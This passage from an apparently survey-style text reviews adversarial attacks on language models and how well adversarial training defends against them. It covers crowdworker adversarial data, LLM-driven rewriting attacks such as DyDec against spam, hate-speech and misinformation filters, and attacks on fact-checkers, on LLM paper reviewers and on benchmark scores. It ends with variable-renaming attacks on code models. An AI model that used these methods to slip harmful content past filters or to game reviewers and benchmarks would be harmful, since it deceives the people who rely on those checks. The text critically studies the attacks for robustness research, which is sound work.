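Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. They gave the workers the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked for five questions on each passage, with the answers highlighted. All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages and earned 75 cents per passage, and those facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled it. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

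The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. The second took the same number per passage at random from all the questions the BERT group had written, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third took the same number from the group that wrote without a model.

They fine-tuned three models on each set. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right, averaged over the three *Beat the AI* test sets and over 12 other question-answering collections.

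| Tests | Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI* | Fooled BERT | 16.9% | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| *Beat the AI* | Random, from the BERT group | 19.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| *Beat the AI* | Written without a model | 17.7% | 24.3% | 20.6% |
| 12 others | Fooled BERT | 23.4% | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| 12 others | Random, from the BERT group | 30.2% | 42.6% | 34.5% |
| 12 others | Written without a model | 33.2% | 43.9% | 35.9% |

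On the 12 other collections, ordinary questions were the best training data for all three models. On nine of the 12, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on the questions that had fooled it, and on six the difference was more than ten points. The main exception was DROP, whose questions people had also written to fool a model.

The random selection beat the successful questions in every column, so trying to fool the model mattered more than succeeding. One likely reason is that successful questions cover a narrower range. BERT seems to have been good at dates and people, and writers learned to avoid those topics. Of the 1,130 validation questions in each set, 148 ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 that fooled BERT.

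Wrong answer keys may be another reason, since they tend to be concentrated among the questions a model appears to get wrong. Kaushik and colleagues didn't test this, and they had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

Mixing the new questions with 23,100 existing ones narrowed the gap from about ten points to about six. BERT then averaged 29.3% on the 12 collections after training with the successful questions and 35.4% after training with the ordinary ones.

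### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Running twenty rounds on thousands of passages would take years, so Wallace and colleagues used only ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects including yellow fever and a badly made squirrel cage. As in Adversarial NLI, crowdworkers wrote hypotheses about a passage, but the task had only two labels, for whether or not the hypothesis definitely follows from the passage.

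Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 in total:

- **No model:** The writers saw no predictions.
- **Fixed model:** The writers tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary NLI data and never changed.
- **Updated model:** The writers started against the same RoBERTa model, but after each round the researchers trained it further on everything this group had written.

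At least three other workers labelled each hypothesis. If they all agreed, the researchers kept it. If not, two more people labelled it, and it stayed only if four of the five agreed. This left 7,684 hypotheses from the first group, 7,102 from the second and 6,911 from the third.

One passage mentions that Michael Faraday's father was the third of ten children. In the last round, a writer working without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage states almost directly. A writer working against the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which also follows from the passage but takes some arithmetic, and the model got it wrong.

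The test examples were written without a model in the loop, because using one would have favoured the adversarial data. Three of the researchers wrote 680 examples about the same ten passages, and five other NLI specialists wrote 320. The researchers removed 21 examples because too many crowdworkers disagreed with the intended label. On the remaining 979, individual crowdworkers agreed with the intended label 93.2% of the time.

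Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but then its benefit levelled off. After twenty rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% when trained on the updated-model data, with 26% fewer errors than when trained on ordinary data. That implies a score of about 79% for ordinary data, or roughly 206 test errors compared with 153 for the updated-model data. The fixed-model data came in between, so having a model in the loop helped, and updating it helped further. All three differences were statistically significant.

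An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a fair comparison would be between ten adversarial rounds and twenty ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial data better value, because collecting more ordinary examples soon brought little improvement.

### More varied sentences and fewer shortcuts

To see why the data differed in value, Wallace and colleagues compared equal-sized samples from the three groups.

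| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the nearest other example (0–100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
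| Hypotheses with over 90% word overlap that follow from the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

The last two rows measure artefacts, patterns that let a model guess the label without doing the task. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than always guessing the more common label. Some of the improvement comes from better balance between the two labels. Always answering "doesn't follow" would be right for 58.5% of the ordinary data and 54.6% of the updated-model data. The hypothesis-only model beat that guess by about 17 points on the first and 15 on the second, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw accuracies.

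Sentence structure grew steadily more complex over the rounds in the updated-model group but stayed about the same in the other two. This fits the idea that an improving model pushes writers towards new kinds of sentences. But the researchers measured variety and complexity without varying either one separately, so the study doesn't show that these properties caused the higher accuracy.

### What ten passages leave open

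RoBERTa had been trained on about 700 examples for each passage, and the test used the same passages. Wallace and colleagues also tested the three final models on MultiNLI and on HANS, which is designed to detect models that rely on word overlap. All three did about as well on these as the model they had started from. The twenty-round result is therefore closer to Kaushik and colleagues' than it first appears, since neither study found that adversarial writing improved performance on ordinary material from elsewhere.

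The advantage was also smaller for a model that hadn't been used to collect the data. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the updated-model data, a 16% reduction in errors. The task also had only two labels, which avoids many disagreements over whether a hypothesis contradicts a passage or merely goes beyond it. With three labels, more of the apparent model errors might have been labelling disputes.

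The number of rounds can't fully explain the different results. The fixed-model data also overtook ordinary data, although its writers wrote against one unchanged model, as Kaushik and colleagues' workers did. The studies differed in other ways too. Wallace and colleagues checked every label, started from a model already trained on the task, and collected hundreds of examples per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues collected about three.

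More rounds may not keep helping, either. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzes a setting in which each new model errs on at most a share ε of its training data, and writers then find all its errors on the underlying task. The next training mixture weights the original data and each earlier model's errors equally.

The second model therefore trains on a mixture that is half original data and half the first model's errors. It can be wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of those errors. Since the first model's errors make up at most ε of the original data, both models are wrong together on at most 2ε² of it. Similar limits apply to a third model, and a majority vote of the three has an error on the order of ε², which is 0.01% if ε is 1%.

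The guarantee stops improving after three rounds because later models can fail on data from earlier rounds. In a mixture of 20 equal parts, each part is only 5% of the data, so a model with a 5% error rate could get one earlier part entirely wrong. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however many rounds are run, the vote can still be wrong on at least ε²/8 of the data in some cases. Random labels make the problem worse, because no model can learn them and they come to fill much of the later training data.

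The proof shows only that progress can stall. When Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on SNLI by giving more weight to misclassified examples, the error stopped falling before it reached zero. But the simulation only reweighted existing sentences, while human writers can write new ones.

### Training on machine-made examples

Automated attacks can supply thousands of training examples without paid writers. Jin and colleagues added successful TextFooler examples to BERT's training data, keeping the original labels. After retraining, the model's accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 18.7%.

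Morris and colleagues found no such gain. They used TextFooler to generate 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 MR training reviews, and the stricter TFAdjusted to generate 825. They trained five models on the original reviews, five with the TextFooler examples added, and five with the TFAdjusted examples added, then attacked them all. Average robustness didn't change significantly. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

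Models trained in the same way varied greatly in robustness, depending on their random starting values and when training stopped. Morris and colleagues suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained just one model of each kind and got a lucky result. That would explain the conflicting findings, but it is a guess.

In both studies, the researchers made the extra examples once and then retrained. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, instead attack the current model before each pass through the training data, much as Wallace and colleagues updated the writers' opponent. Their attack, A2T, swaps in near-synonyms but ranks words by gradients, which is faster than deleting them one at a time. These are the success rates of four attacks on BERT before and after training with A2T:

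| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| SememePSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

Training protected the models well against A2T itself but much less against most other attacks. TextFooler's success on MR hardly changed, which agrees with the null result on the same reviews.

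Even on IMDB, retraining protected BERT less than a test on old examples would suggest. The retrained model correctly classified 94% of the TextFooler examples that had fooled the original model, but a new TextFooler attack, using different words, still succeeded 66% of the time.

Training on poor examples can also lower ordinary accuracy. A version of A2T that took its replacement words from a masked language model did so on all four test sets, including a drop from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI. Yoo and Qi suspect that some of the new words changed the correct label, which fits what human readers found with BAE. Ordinary accuracy on IMDB also fell gradually during training in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), whereas standard A2T raised it slightly.

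### Practising on typos

Synonym attacks are slow to run, so training on cruder examples that are faster to make would save time if it worked as well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) with DeepWordBug, which makes typos such as "pKorly" for "poorly". They trained DistilBERT for one pass on ordinary data and four on newly made adversarial examples, then attacked it with TextFooler. The table shows its accuracy under that attack.

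| Training | Film reviews (MR) | Offensive tweets | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 5.5% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| With DeepWordBug | 9.3% | 19.2% | 17.3% |
| With TextFooler | 17.7% | 43.2% | 26.1% |

Training on typos protected slightly against TextFooler, and training on TextFooler's examples protected much more. The latter also gave good protection against PWWS, which takes its synonyms from a different source. Dyrmishi and colleagues call TextFooler's examples realistic, but their later study of 378 readers gives reason to doubt that, so the comparison is better understood as one between typos and word swaps.

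The gain on film reviews also conflicts with Morris and colleagues' result. Making new TextFooler examples for each pass may explain the difference, but the studies also used different models and different mixtures of ordinary and altered text. Even with the gain, the model was still easy to fool, classifying 17.7% of reviews correctly under attack.

### What each kind of data teaches

A machine-made example repeats an existing text in slightly different words and keeps its label, so it mainly teaches a model to ignore that kind of change. Yoo and Qi found signs of this in BERT, where training moved the internal representations of original and altered texts closer together. A person can write about something the training data doesn't cover, such as how many uncles and aunts Faraday had. Wallace and colleagues argue that this freedom makes human examples more varied than machine-made ones.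 That is plausible, but none of these studies trained the same model on both kinds of example and compared the results.

Machine-made data does not seem to fall short simply because there is too little of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the DeepWordBug training from five passes to 20, but it never matched five passes with TextFooler. When Yoo and Qi varied the share of the IMDB training data they attacked, attacking 20% gave a more robust model than attacking larger shares.

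A better-supported explanation is that any sample of altered texts leaves out nearly all possible combinations of synonyms. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) instead calculated an upper limit on the model's error across every permitted combination of swaps, and trained the model to reduce that limit. Accuracy on IMDB under attack was 8% with ordinary training, 35% with altered examples added to the training data and 75% with the new method. However, the guarantee covers only the permitted swaps, and a similar guarantee gave no protection against the phrases AdvExpander inserts.

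## Large language models as attackers and as targets

Most of the experiments so far attacked classifiers trained on thousands of labelled texts. Many people now classify text by describing the task to a large language model in a prompt, which changes the attacker's problem.

A prompted model answers in words, so someone has to convert each reply into a label and decide how to count replies that fit no label. If these count as errors, an attack can succeed without producing a wrong answer. The attacker may not have access to confidence scores, as in other hard-label attacks. Every query costs money and may take several seconds. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt, so an attacker who tries enough versions will sometimes succeed by luck.

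The attacker can use a language model too, and have it revise each rewrite after learning that the last one failed.

### One model in five roles

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, built an attack called Dynamic Deceptor, or DyDec, in which one language model plays five roles under different prompts. It is a hard-label attack and works as follows:

1. The target model classifies the text. The attack continues only if the answer is correct.
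2. A "reasoning" model suggests why the text received that label.
3. A "red" model turns this explanation into instructions for rewriting the text.
4. An "attacking" model follows the instructions and writes a new version.
5. The target classifies the new version, and a "similarity checker" scores its closeness to the original from 1 to 10.
6. If the label has changed and the similarity score is high enough, the attack stops. Otherwise, the reasoning model looks for the cause of the failure, the red model revises its instructions, and the attack returns to step 4, for up to eight rounds.

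A simpler version, Static Deceptor (StaDec), drops the reasoning and red models. Its attacking model receives fixed instructions and, after each round, feedback on whether its text fooled the target and stayed close enough to the original.

Sultana and colleagues tested both on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024. They attacked only texts that a filter should catch: spam, hateful or offensive tweets, toxic comments and false political claims. One of the two spam collections had 300 texts, and each of the other sets had 100. The table shows DyDec's success rates. In the middle column, GPT-4o played every role except the target.

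| Task | GPT-4o attacks GPT-4o | GPT-4o attacks Llama | Llama attacks Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 53.1% | 63.5% |
| Spam, second collection | 47.4% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 93.1% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 60.9% | 100% |

An earlier attack, PromptAttack, also has a language model write typos, synonyms and paraphrases, but doesn't use the target's answer. It succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on these tasks. Feedback seems to matter more than the elaborate division of roles, since StaDec's success rate was within five percentage points of DyDec's on four of the five tasks against GPT-4o. StaDec was far behind only on spam text messages, where it succeeded 25.3% of the time. It cost 1.5 cents per text, compared with 7 cents for DyDec.

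In the last two columns of the table, which have the same target, the stronger writer did worse on every task. This counts against Sultana and colleagues' conclusion that success depends heavily on how well the attacker's model writes. The similarity checker is a more likely explanation. A rewrite needed a score of at least 7 out of 10 from GPT-4o but only 6 from Llama. Llama was also a poor judge, and gave high scores to StaDec rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message. When the researchers raised Llama's threshold from 5 to 7, DyDec's success on spam text messages fell from 62.9% to 40.6%.

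### Rewrites that remove the offence

No human readers checked whether DyDec's rewrites kept their labels, and the published examples give reason to doubt that they all did. One offensive tweet rates a woman's looks out of ten and uses an insult for her. The red model was instructed to remove any offensive language and make the tweet respectful. Its rewrite calls her "this person" and is arguably no longer offensive, so a filter that lets it through may be classifying it correctly.

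Another example starts from the false claim that a congressman was responsible for a government loan guarantee to a failed solar company. The reasoning model pointed out that a government department had made that decision. In the rewrite, he only "supported" the guarantee, which could be true even though the original claim is false.

Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that the rewritten tweets and comments seemed less aggressive. They also found that the attacking model sometimes added fictional scenarios to false claims, and that these versions still received high similarity scores. The 96.8% success rate on hateful tweets therefore probably reflects GPT-4o's tendency to clean up a text more than its weakness as a filter.

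The spam results are more convincing, because a message can change its wording completely and still serve the spammer's purpose. One rewrite replaced an "important customer service announcement" with a polite note about billing, but still asked the reader to call the number. Many other rewrites replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. A spammer could restore the real ones, but the filter might then catch the message.

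Ordinary similarity scores would not have reliably shown whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. The Universal Sentence Encoder gives the billing note only 0.29, but 0.82 to a pair of sentences that call the same project a complete success and a complete failure. GPT-4o gave that pair the lowest possible score, so it is better at detecting plain contradictions, but it still accepted rewrites that were no longer offensive or false.

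The same problem affects the transfer test. Sultana and colleagues ran DyDec's successful examples on smaller classifiers not used in the attack. The examples written with GPT-4o fooled these classifiers 86% to 99% of the time on spam, 100% on hateful tweets, 68% on toxic comments and 72% on false claims. TextFooler's examples transferred poorly because they depended on quirks of one trained model. Any good classifier should give a new label to a tweet that is no longer hateful, so perfect transfer may mean the examples are invalid.

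Attempts to detect the rewrites mostly failed. A filter for improbable wording missed at least 91% of DyDec's examples when set to flag no more than 1% of ordinary texts. Fluent text is likely to evade such a filter whether or not it keeps its original label.

### Word swaps on a small budget

Word substitution also works against prompted models, even when the attacker sees only labels. Guo and colleagues designed LBA, the hard-label attack described earlier, for budgets as small as 50 queries. Before it spends a query on a proposed change to the text, it scores the proposal:

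π = A × Q

A is higher for positions where changes have often produced a wrong label so far. Q is a weighted sum of four measures of quality, with half the weight on how few words remain changed, a quarter on similarity, and the rest on grammar and fluency. If c is the current text and p the proposal, the attack then computes

α = min(1, [π(p) · g(c|p)] / [π(c) · g(p|c)])

where the g terms adjust for how similar each version is to the original. It queries the target only if α exceeds a random number between 0 and a fixed limit. If that limit is 1, a proposal with an α of 0.6 has a 60% chance of a query. The randomness lets the attack occasionally accept a worse text on the way to a better one, which a greedy search can't do.

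The table shows the results for 500 texts from each test set, with 50 queries per text on MR and 200 on Yelp.

| Target | Success, MR | Words changed, MR | Success, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 90.7% | 14.0% | 97.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B), prompted | 89.6% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna (7B), prompted | 96.6% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.7% | 19.8% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

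Guo and colleagues call the last target GPT-4o, although the version they list is a variant of the smaller GPT-4o mini. It was the hardest target to fool. LBA and the other hard-label attacks in the comparison have the same success rates because they all start from the same random alterations. LBA's advantage is the quality of the altered text. Against GPT-4o, it changed about a fifth of the words, while the others changed about a third.

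Ten volunteers labelled only the LBA examples made against BERT. Their labels matched the original sentiment for 70.4% of the MR examples and 90.6% of the longer IMDB reviews. If the MR figure also held for GPT-4o, about 50% of attacks would fool the model while preserving the original sentiment. The rate may well be lower, because better models make fewer real mistakes.

RL-ATTACK needs even fewer queries, but it relies on confidence scores, and its NLI targets are fine-tuned BERT models. Chen and colleagues train the attacker by reinforcement learning. During training, it replaces words at random positions, receives a reward equal to the drop in the target's confidence in the correct label, and becomes more likely to choose words that earned high rewards. During an attack, it ranks words by the effect of deleting each one and tries up to 40 replacements for each of the top three.

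On the two MultiNLI test sets, this cut BERT's accuracy to 0.9% and 0.8%, using 15 and 16 queries. Most of the drop comes from letting BERT propose words freely, not from training. Without any training, the same attacker cut accuracy to 3.0% and 2.1%. On SNLI, accuracy fell to 5.7% without training and 2.0% with it.

Those words may change the correct answer. RL-ATTACK's reward can include a similarity score, but it has no weight in the reported NLI experiments, and Chen and colleagues describe no check by human readers. The share of words changed is also hard to compare with other attacks. They report 5.1% for SNLI, but changing one word of a typical eight-word sentence changes 12.5% of it. The 5.1% is presumably a share of both sentences in each pair, including the unchanged first one, which TextFooler's 18.5% leaves out.

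### Rewriting claims for fact-checking systems

A language model is often only one part of a larger system. An automated fact-checker, for example, typically searches for evidence about a claim, then has a model compare the claim with the evidence. The attacker sees the verdict but can't tell whether the search or the comparison went wrong.

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on four such systems by a pair of GPT-4o agents. One agent rewrites the claim, and the other uses the failed attempts to revise the first agent's instructions. The agents can query the system ten times per claim and see only its verdict, "true" or "false". A rewrite must also meet thresholds on two similarity scores, pass a GPT-4o check that the central assertion is unchanged, and pass a GPT-4o mini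 check of grammar and readability.

The researchers used 500 political claims. The "fixed instructions" column shows the results when the second agent is absent.

| System | How it works | Accuracy before | Success, fixed instructions | Success, both agents | Best word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | Google search, GPT-4o mini | 82.4% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| ICL | Google search, Qwen2-VL-72B | 71.2% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
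| Perplexity | Live web search, Sonar model | 86.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | Older system that matches words | 61.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 26.6% |

The second agent added four to ten points on the three newer systems, so most of the success comes from simply rewriting the claim. ClaimBuster's dramatic result includes many cases where it returned a response that it had too little information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as errors. A reworded claim could therefore "succeed" simply because the system found no match for it.

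Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with word-level attacks is uneven. TextFooler and the others need confidence scores, so the researchers ran them against a RoBERTa classifier and then tried the resulting text on the real systems. The word-level attacks were also limited to ten queries. The claims average 103 characters (roughly 17 words), so TextFooler would run out of queries before it had ranked all the words in an average claim.

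Successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They also hedged more, with words such as "reportedly", "might" and "potentially". Hedging can change whether a claim is true, though Bethany and colleagues treat it as a change of style. For example, "the senator reportedly took a bribe" may be true even if the senator never took one. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong could therefore be correct.

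Human readers did not check the successful rewrites. Three annotators had judged 200 other pairs of claims to set the similarity thresholds. Their agreement on whether two claims meant the same thing was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A simple defence, in which GPT-4o first rewrote each claim in plainer language, considerably reduced the attack's success, to 20.8% on Verifact, 10.6% on ICL and 10.4% on Perplexity. GPT-4o's instructions included removing ambiguous qualifiers, so the defence may work partly by turning a hedged claim back into the original.

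The attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim. Against Perplexity, that comes to $1.50 to $2.50 per success, more than the cost of paying people to write and check an Adversarial NLI example in 2019, which was about $1.

### Raising a machine's score for a research paper

Some reviewers of scientific papers use language models to help write their reports, which gives authors a reason to word their papers to suit the models. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested typos, word swaps and changes of style against GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1, all released in 2024 or early 2025.

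Because a research paper is too long to search word by word, the attack first has the model review the unaltered paper. It then finds passages whose wording reappears in the review and edits only those passages. Each model scored papers from 1 to 10 on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. An attack succeeded if the total score, out of 80, rose by at least one point.

These are the results for GPT-4o on 523 machine-learning papers. The last two columns come from a separate test in which 31 master's and doctoral students first guessed which of two papers was altered, then tried to find the altered paragraph in a paper. The percentages in those columns include only students who answered.

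| Attack | Success rate | Average rise in total | Queries | Picked the altered paper | Found the paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 90% | 4.4 | 51 | 62% | 96% |
| PuncAttack (stray punctuation) | 87% | 4.1 | 64 | 88% | 69% |
| TextFooler | 92% | 4.7 | 52 | 63% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack | 89% | 4.7 | 56 | 50% | 8% |
| StyleAdv (biblical style) | 92% | 4.7 | 32 | 73% | 21% |

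The success rates for the other three models ranged from 71% to 92%. All the attacks seem to work, and about equally well, which is suspicious given how different they are. An average rise of 4.7 points is also only about 0.6 points per aspect.

Chance may explain much of it. Lin and colleagues ran the models with some randomness, so a model can give the same paper different scores on different runs. Suppose an unaltered paper gains a point on 5% of repeat runs. Scoring it 50 times and keeping the best result would then produce a gain 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Their significance test compares the best score from many attempts with a single score for the original, so it can't separate the effect of the edits from the effect of repeated attempts. A fair control would score the original paper just as many times.

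The students judged whether the changes were noticeable, not whether they preserved the paper's meaning. BERT-Attack's changes were the hardest to spot, but in one example it changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reverses the technical claim. TextFooler changed "model" to "paragon" in the same sentence.

### Lowering one model's benchmark score

Developers compare language models by their scores on shared tests, so someone might want to reword a test to lower a particular competitor's score. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tried this on 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They used attacks from TextAttack with the added constraint that an edit counts only if it makes the target model answer wrongly while the other models still answer correctly.

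The attacks could change the question and the general instruction, but not the answer options. The search used the probabilities each model assigned to the letters A to D, which the researchers could read because they ran the models themselves. The table shows accuracy before and after the BAE attack with the added constraint.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Accuracy of the models to be spared |
|---|---|---|
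| Mistral-7B | 59% → 46% | Qwen2-7B: 74% → 74%; Llama-3.1-8B: 69% → 71% |
| Qwen2-7B | 74% → 58% | Qwen2-1.5B: 58% → 62% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 69% → 59% | Llama-3.2-3B: 59% → 60%; Llama-3.2-1B: 45% → 45% |

In the last two rows, the larger model dropped below a much smaller one from the same family. Typos lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy less, to 68% in the same comparison. Bowman and Dahl had warned that tests built from one model's errors distort rankings, and these results show that someone could also distort them deliberately with an existing test.

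Some of the larger effects in the paper are unreliable. For several combinations of models, Dubrovsky and colleagues had results only for college chemistry after the attack, but compared them with accuracy on all subjects before it. A drop from 69% to 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, for example, may largely reflect the difficulty of chemistry.

They report no check by human readers. BAE's word swaps often changed the sentiment of short reviews, and changing one word can also change the correct answer to an exam question. The added constraint gives some protection, because if other models still answer a question as before, its correct answer probably hasn't changed. AdvGLUE's filter had the opposite effect because it kept only examples that fooled every model, and those were more likely to be examples whose correct answer had changed.

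Some errors may also have come from the format of the reply rather than a misunderstanding of the question. The models could produce only one token (a word or part of one), and a reply that wasn't a valid letter counted as wrong. One edit changed the cue "Answer:" to "note", which could disrupt the format without affecting the model's ability to answer the question.

Dubrovsky and colleagues also trained a separate language model to paraphrase questions, using pairs in which one paraphrase had worked well and the other badly. After three rounds of training, its paraphrases lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 81% to 71%, while the other models' scores changed by a few points. Raising a chosen model's score was harder. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by five points, but Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 16, so the questions had not become easier in general.

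### What remains open for newer models

GPT-4o and the open models in these experiments are far weaker than current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The newest target in the six studies is GPT-5.4-mini, which Chen and colleagues used only to test whether RL-ATTACK could elicit forbidden content. The success rates for wrong answers and misclassification are therefore not reliable estimates for the models people use now.

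Crude changes may work less well against better models. PromptAttack's unguided edits hardly ever fooled GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B, and random synonym swaps fooled GPT-4o less often than they fooled the smaller prompted models. The success of rewriting with feedback is harder to predict, because the attacker can also switch to a better model. A better model would also make a stricter similarity checker, and stricter checking lowered the success rate in the DyDec experiments.

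Humanity's First Exam showed that even the best models of late 2026 can answer closely related versions of an easy question inconsistently. But most of the errors involved pictures, and no attacker had searched for wording that would make a particular model fail. The result therefore gives little indication of how often a determined attacker could change a current model's classification of a text.

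It is also unclear whether people or language models would be better at this. In the 2026 contest over true and invented stories, Llama 3.3 did only slightly better than people overall (roughly 46% against 40%), but the target was a trained classifier that revealed its confidence. A prompted model that returns only a label would give both people and models less feedback.

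## Renaming variables to mislead models that classify and search code

In text, an attacker can only estimate whether a change has preserved the correct answer, because even a near-synonym can alter it. In program code, an attacker can rename a variable without changing what the program does, as long as the new name replaces the old one everywhere and nothing else uses it. This is because a computer uses the names of variables, functions and classes, called identifiers, only to tell one item from another. But models trained on human-written code rely partly on names, because a variable named `password` usually holds a password.

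Most experiments attack fine-tuned versions of CodeBERT or similar models. CodeBERT, a 2020 model, has RoBERTa's design and was trained on both code and text. The 2026 studies also attack some newer targets.

### What a renaming guarantees

This short function in the language C is meant to add up a list of n numbers:

```
int add_up(int *values, int n) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i <= n; i++) total += values[i];
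    return total;
}
```

The function has a bug. Its loop should run only while `i` is less than `n`, but it runs once more and reads past the end of the list. Renaming `total` to `count` leaves the bug in place, as long as all three occurrences change. If only two change, the program no longer compiles. Renaming `total` to `n` would also stop the program from compiling, because the function already has an `n`. Renaming it to `i` would be worse, because the program would compile but add the numbers to its loop counter.

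Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, define this formally, writing E(i|x) for the output of program x on input i. An altered program x̂ is an adversarial example if it obeys the rules of the language, if E(i|x̂) = E(i|x) for every legal input i, and if the model's output is correct for x but wrong for x̂. The condition on program outputs takes the place of the similarity scores used for text, and a consistent renaming satisfies it automatically. Renaming is one of several semantics-preserving transformations, meaning changes to a program's text that don't affect its behaviour. Others, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or reordering independent statements, are easier to get wrong.

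Researchers have mainly attacked four tasks that involve classifying or finding code:

- **Defect detection:** Does this function contain a security flaw?
- **Clone detection:** Do these two functions do the same thing?
- **Authorship attribution:** Which of a known group of programmers wrote this code?
- **Code search:** Which functions best match a request in ordinary language?

Authorship differs from the other three because its correct answer doesn't depend on what the program does. Names are part of a programmer's style, so renaming removes some of the evidence a fair judge would use, even though the author hasn't changed.

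### MHM: random names

Zhang and colleagues' attack, MHM, repeatedly picks an identifier at random, picks a random new name for it and runs the target model on the result. If C is the model's confidence in the correct label, the attack accepts the new name with probability

min(1, (1 − C_new) / (1 − C_old))

A name that lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 2, so the attack always accepts it. One that raises the confidence to 0.95 gives 0.5, so the attack accepts it half the time. The hard-label attack LBA uses a similar rule.

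Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on two classifiers that identify which of 104 programming problems a program solves. MHM succeeded 71.3% of the time against a recurrent network with 92.9% accuracy, and 92.1% of the time against ASTNN, a network that uses the program's grammatical structure and has 98.2% accuracy. They also ran the genetic attack designed for English sentences on the recurrent network. It changed the answer for 92.5% of programs, but only 11.1% of its altered programs were valid, so its success rate was 10.3%.

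### ALERT: names that fit the context

MHM can choose names that look absurd. For example, it renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler` in a function that checks whether a buffer is empty. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* that such names matter because other programmers review code before accepting it. Their attack, ALERT, renamed the same variable to `queue`.

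Almost every part of ALERT has a counterpart in the attacks on text:

| Step in ALERT | Text attack with a similar step | What differs for code |
|---|---|---|
| A masked language model proposes names | BAE and BERT-Attack | Names must be legal and not already in use |
| Keep the 30 names closest to the original in context | TextFooler's similarity check | The comparison covers the name, not the whole program |
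| Rank variables by importance | TextFooler and BERT-Attack | The score adds up all occurrences of a variable |
| Replace variables greedily | TextFooler | Every occurrence changes at once |
| If that fails, run a genetic search | Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack | The search starts from the greedy attack's best names |

To propose names, ALERT splits each identifier into pieces, so that `index2dict` becomes "index", "2" and "dict". The pretrained model suggests replacements for each piece, and the attack joins them into new names. It then measures the importance of a variable v by hiding each occurrence behind an "unknown" marker:

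importance(v) = Σ [M(c) − M(c without occurrence i)]

M is the target model's confidence in the correct label for program c, and the sum runs over all occurrences of v. A variable that has little effect at each occurrence can therefore rank high if it appears often.

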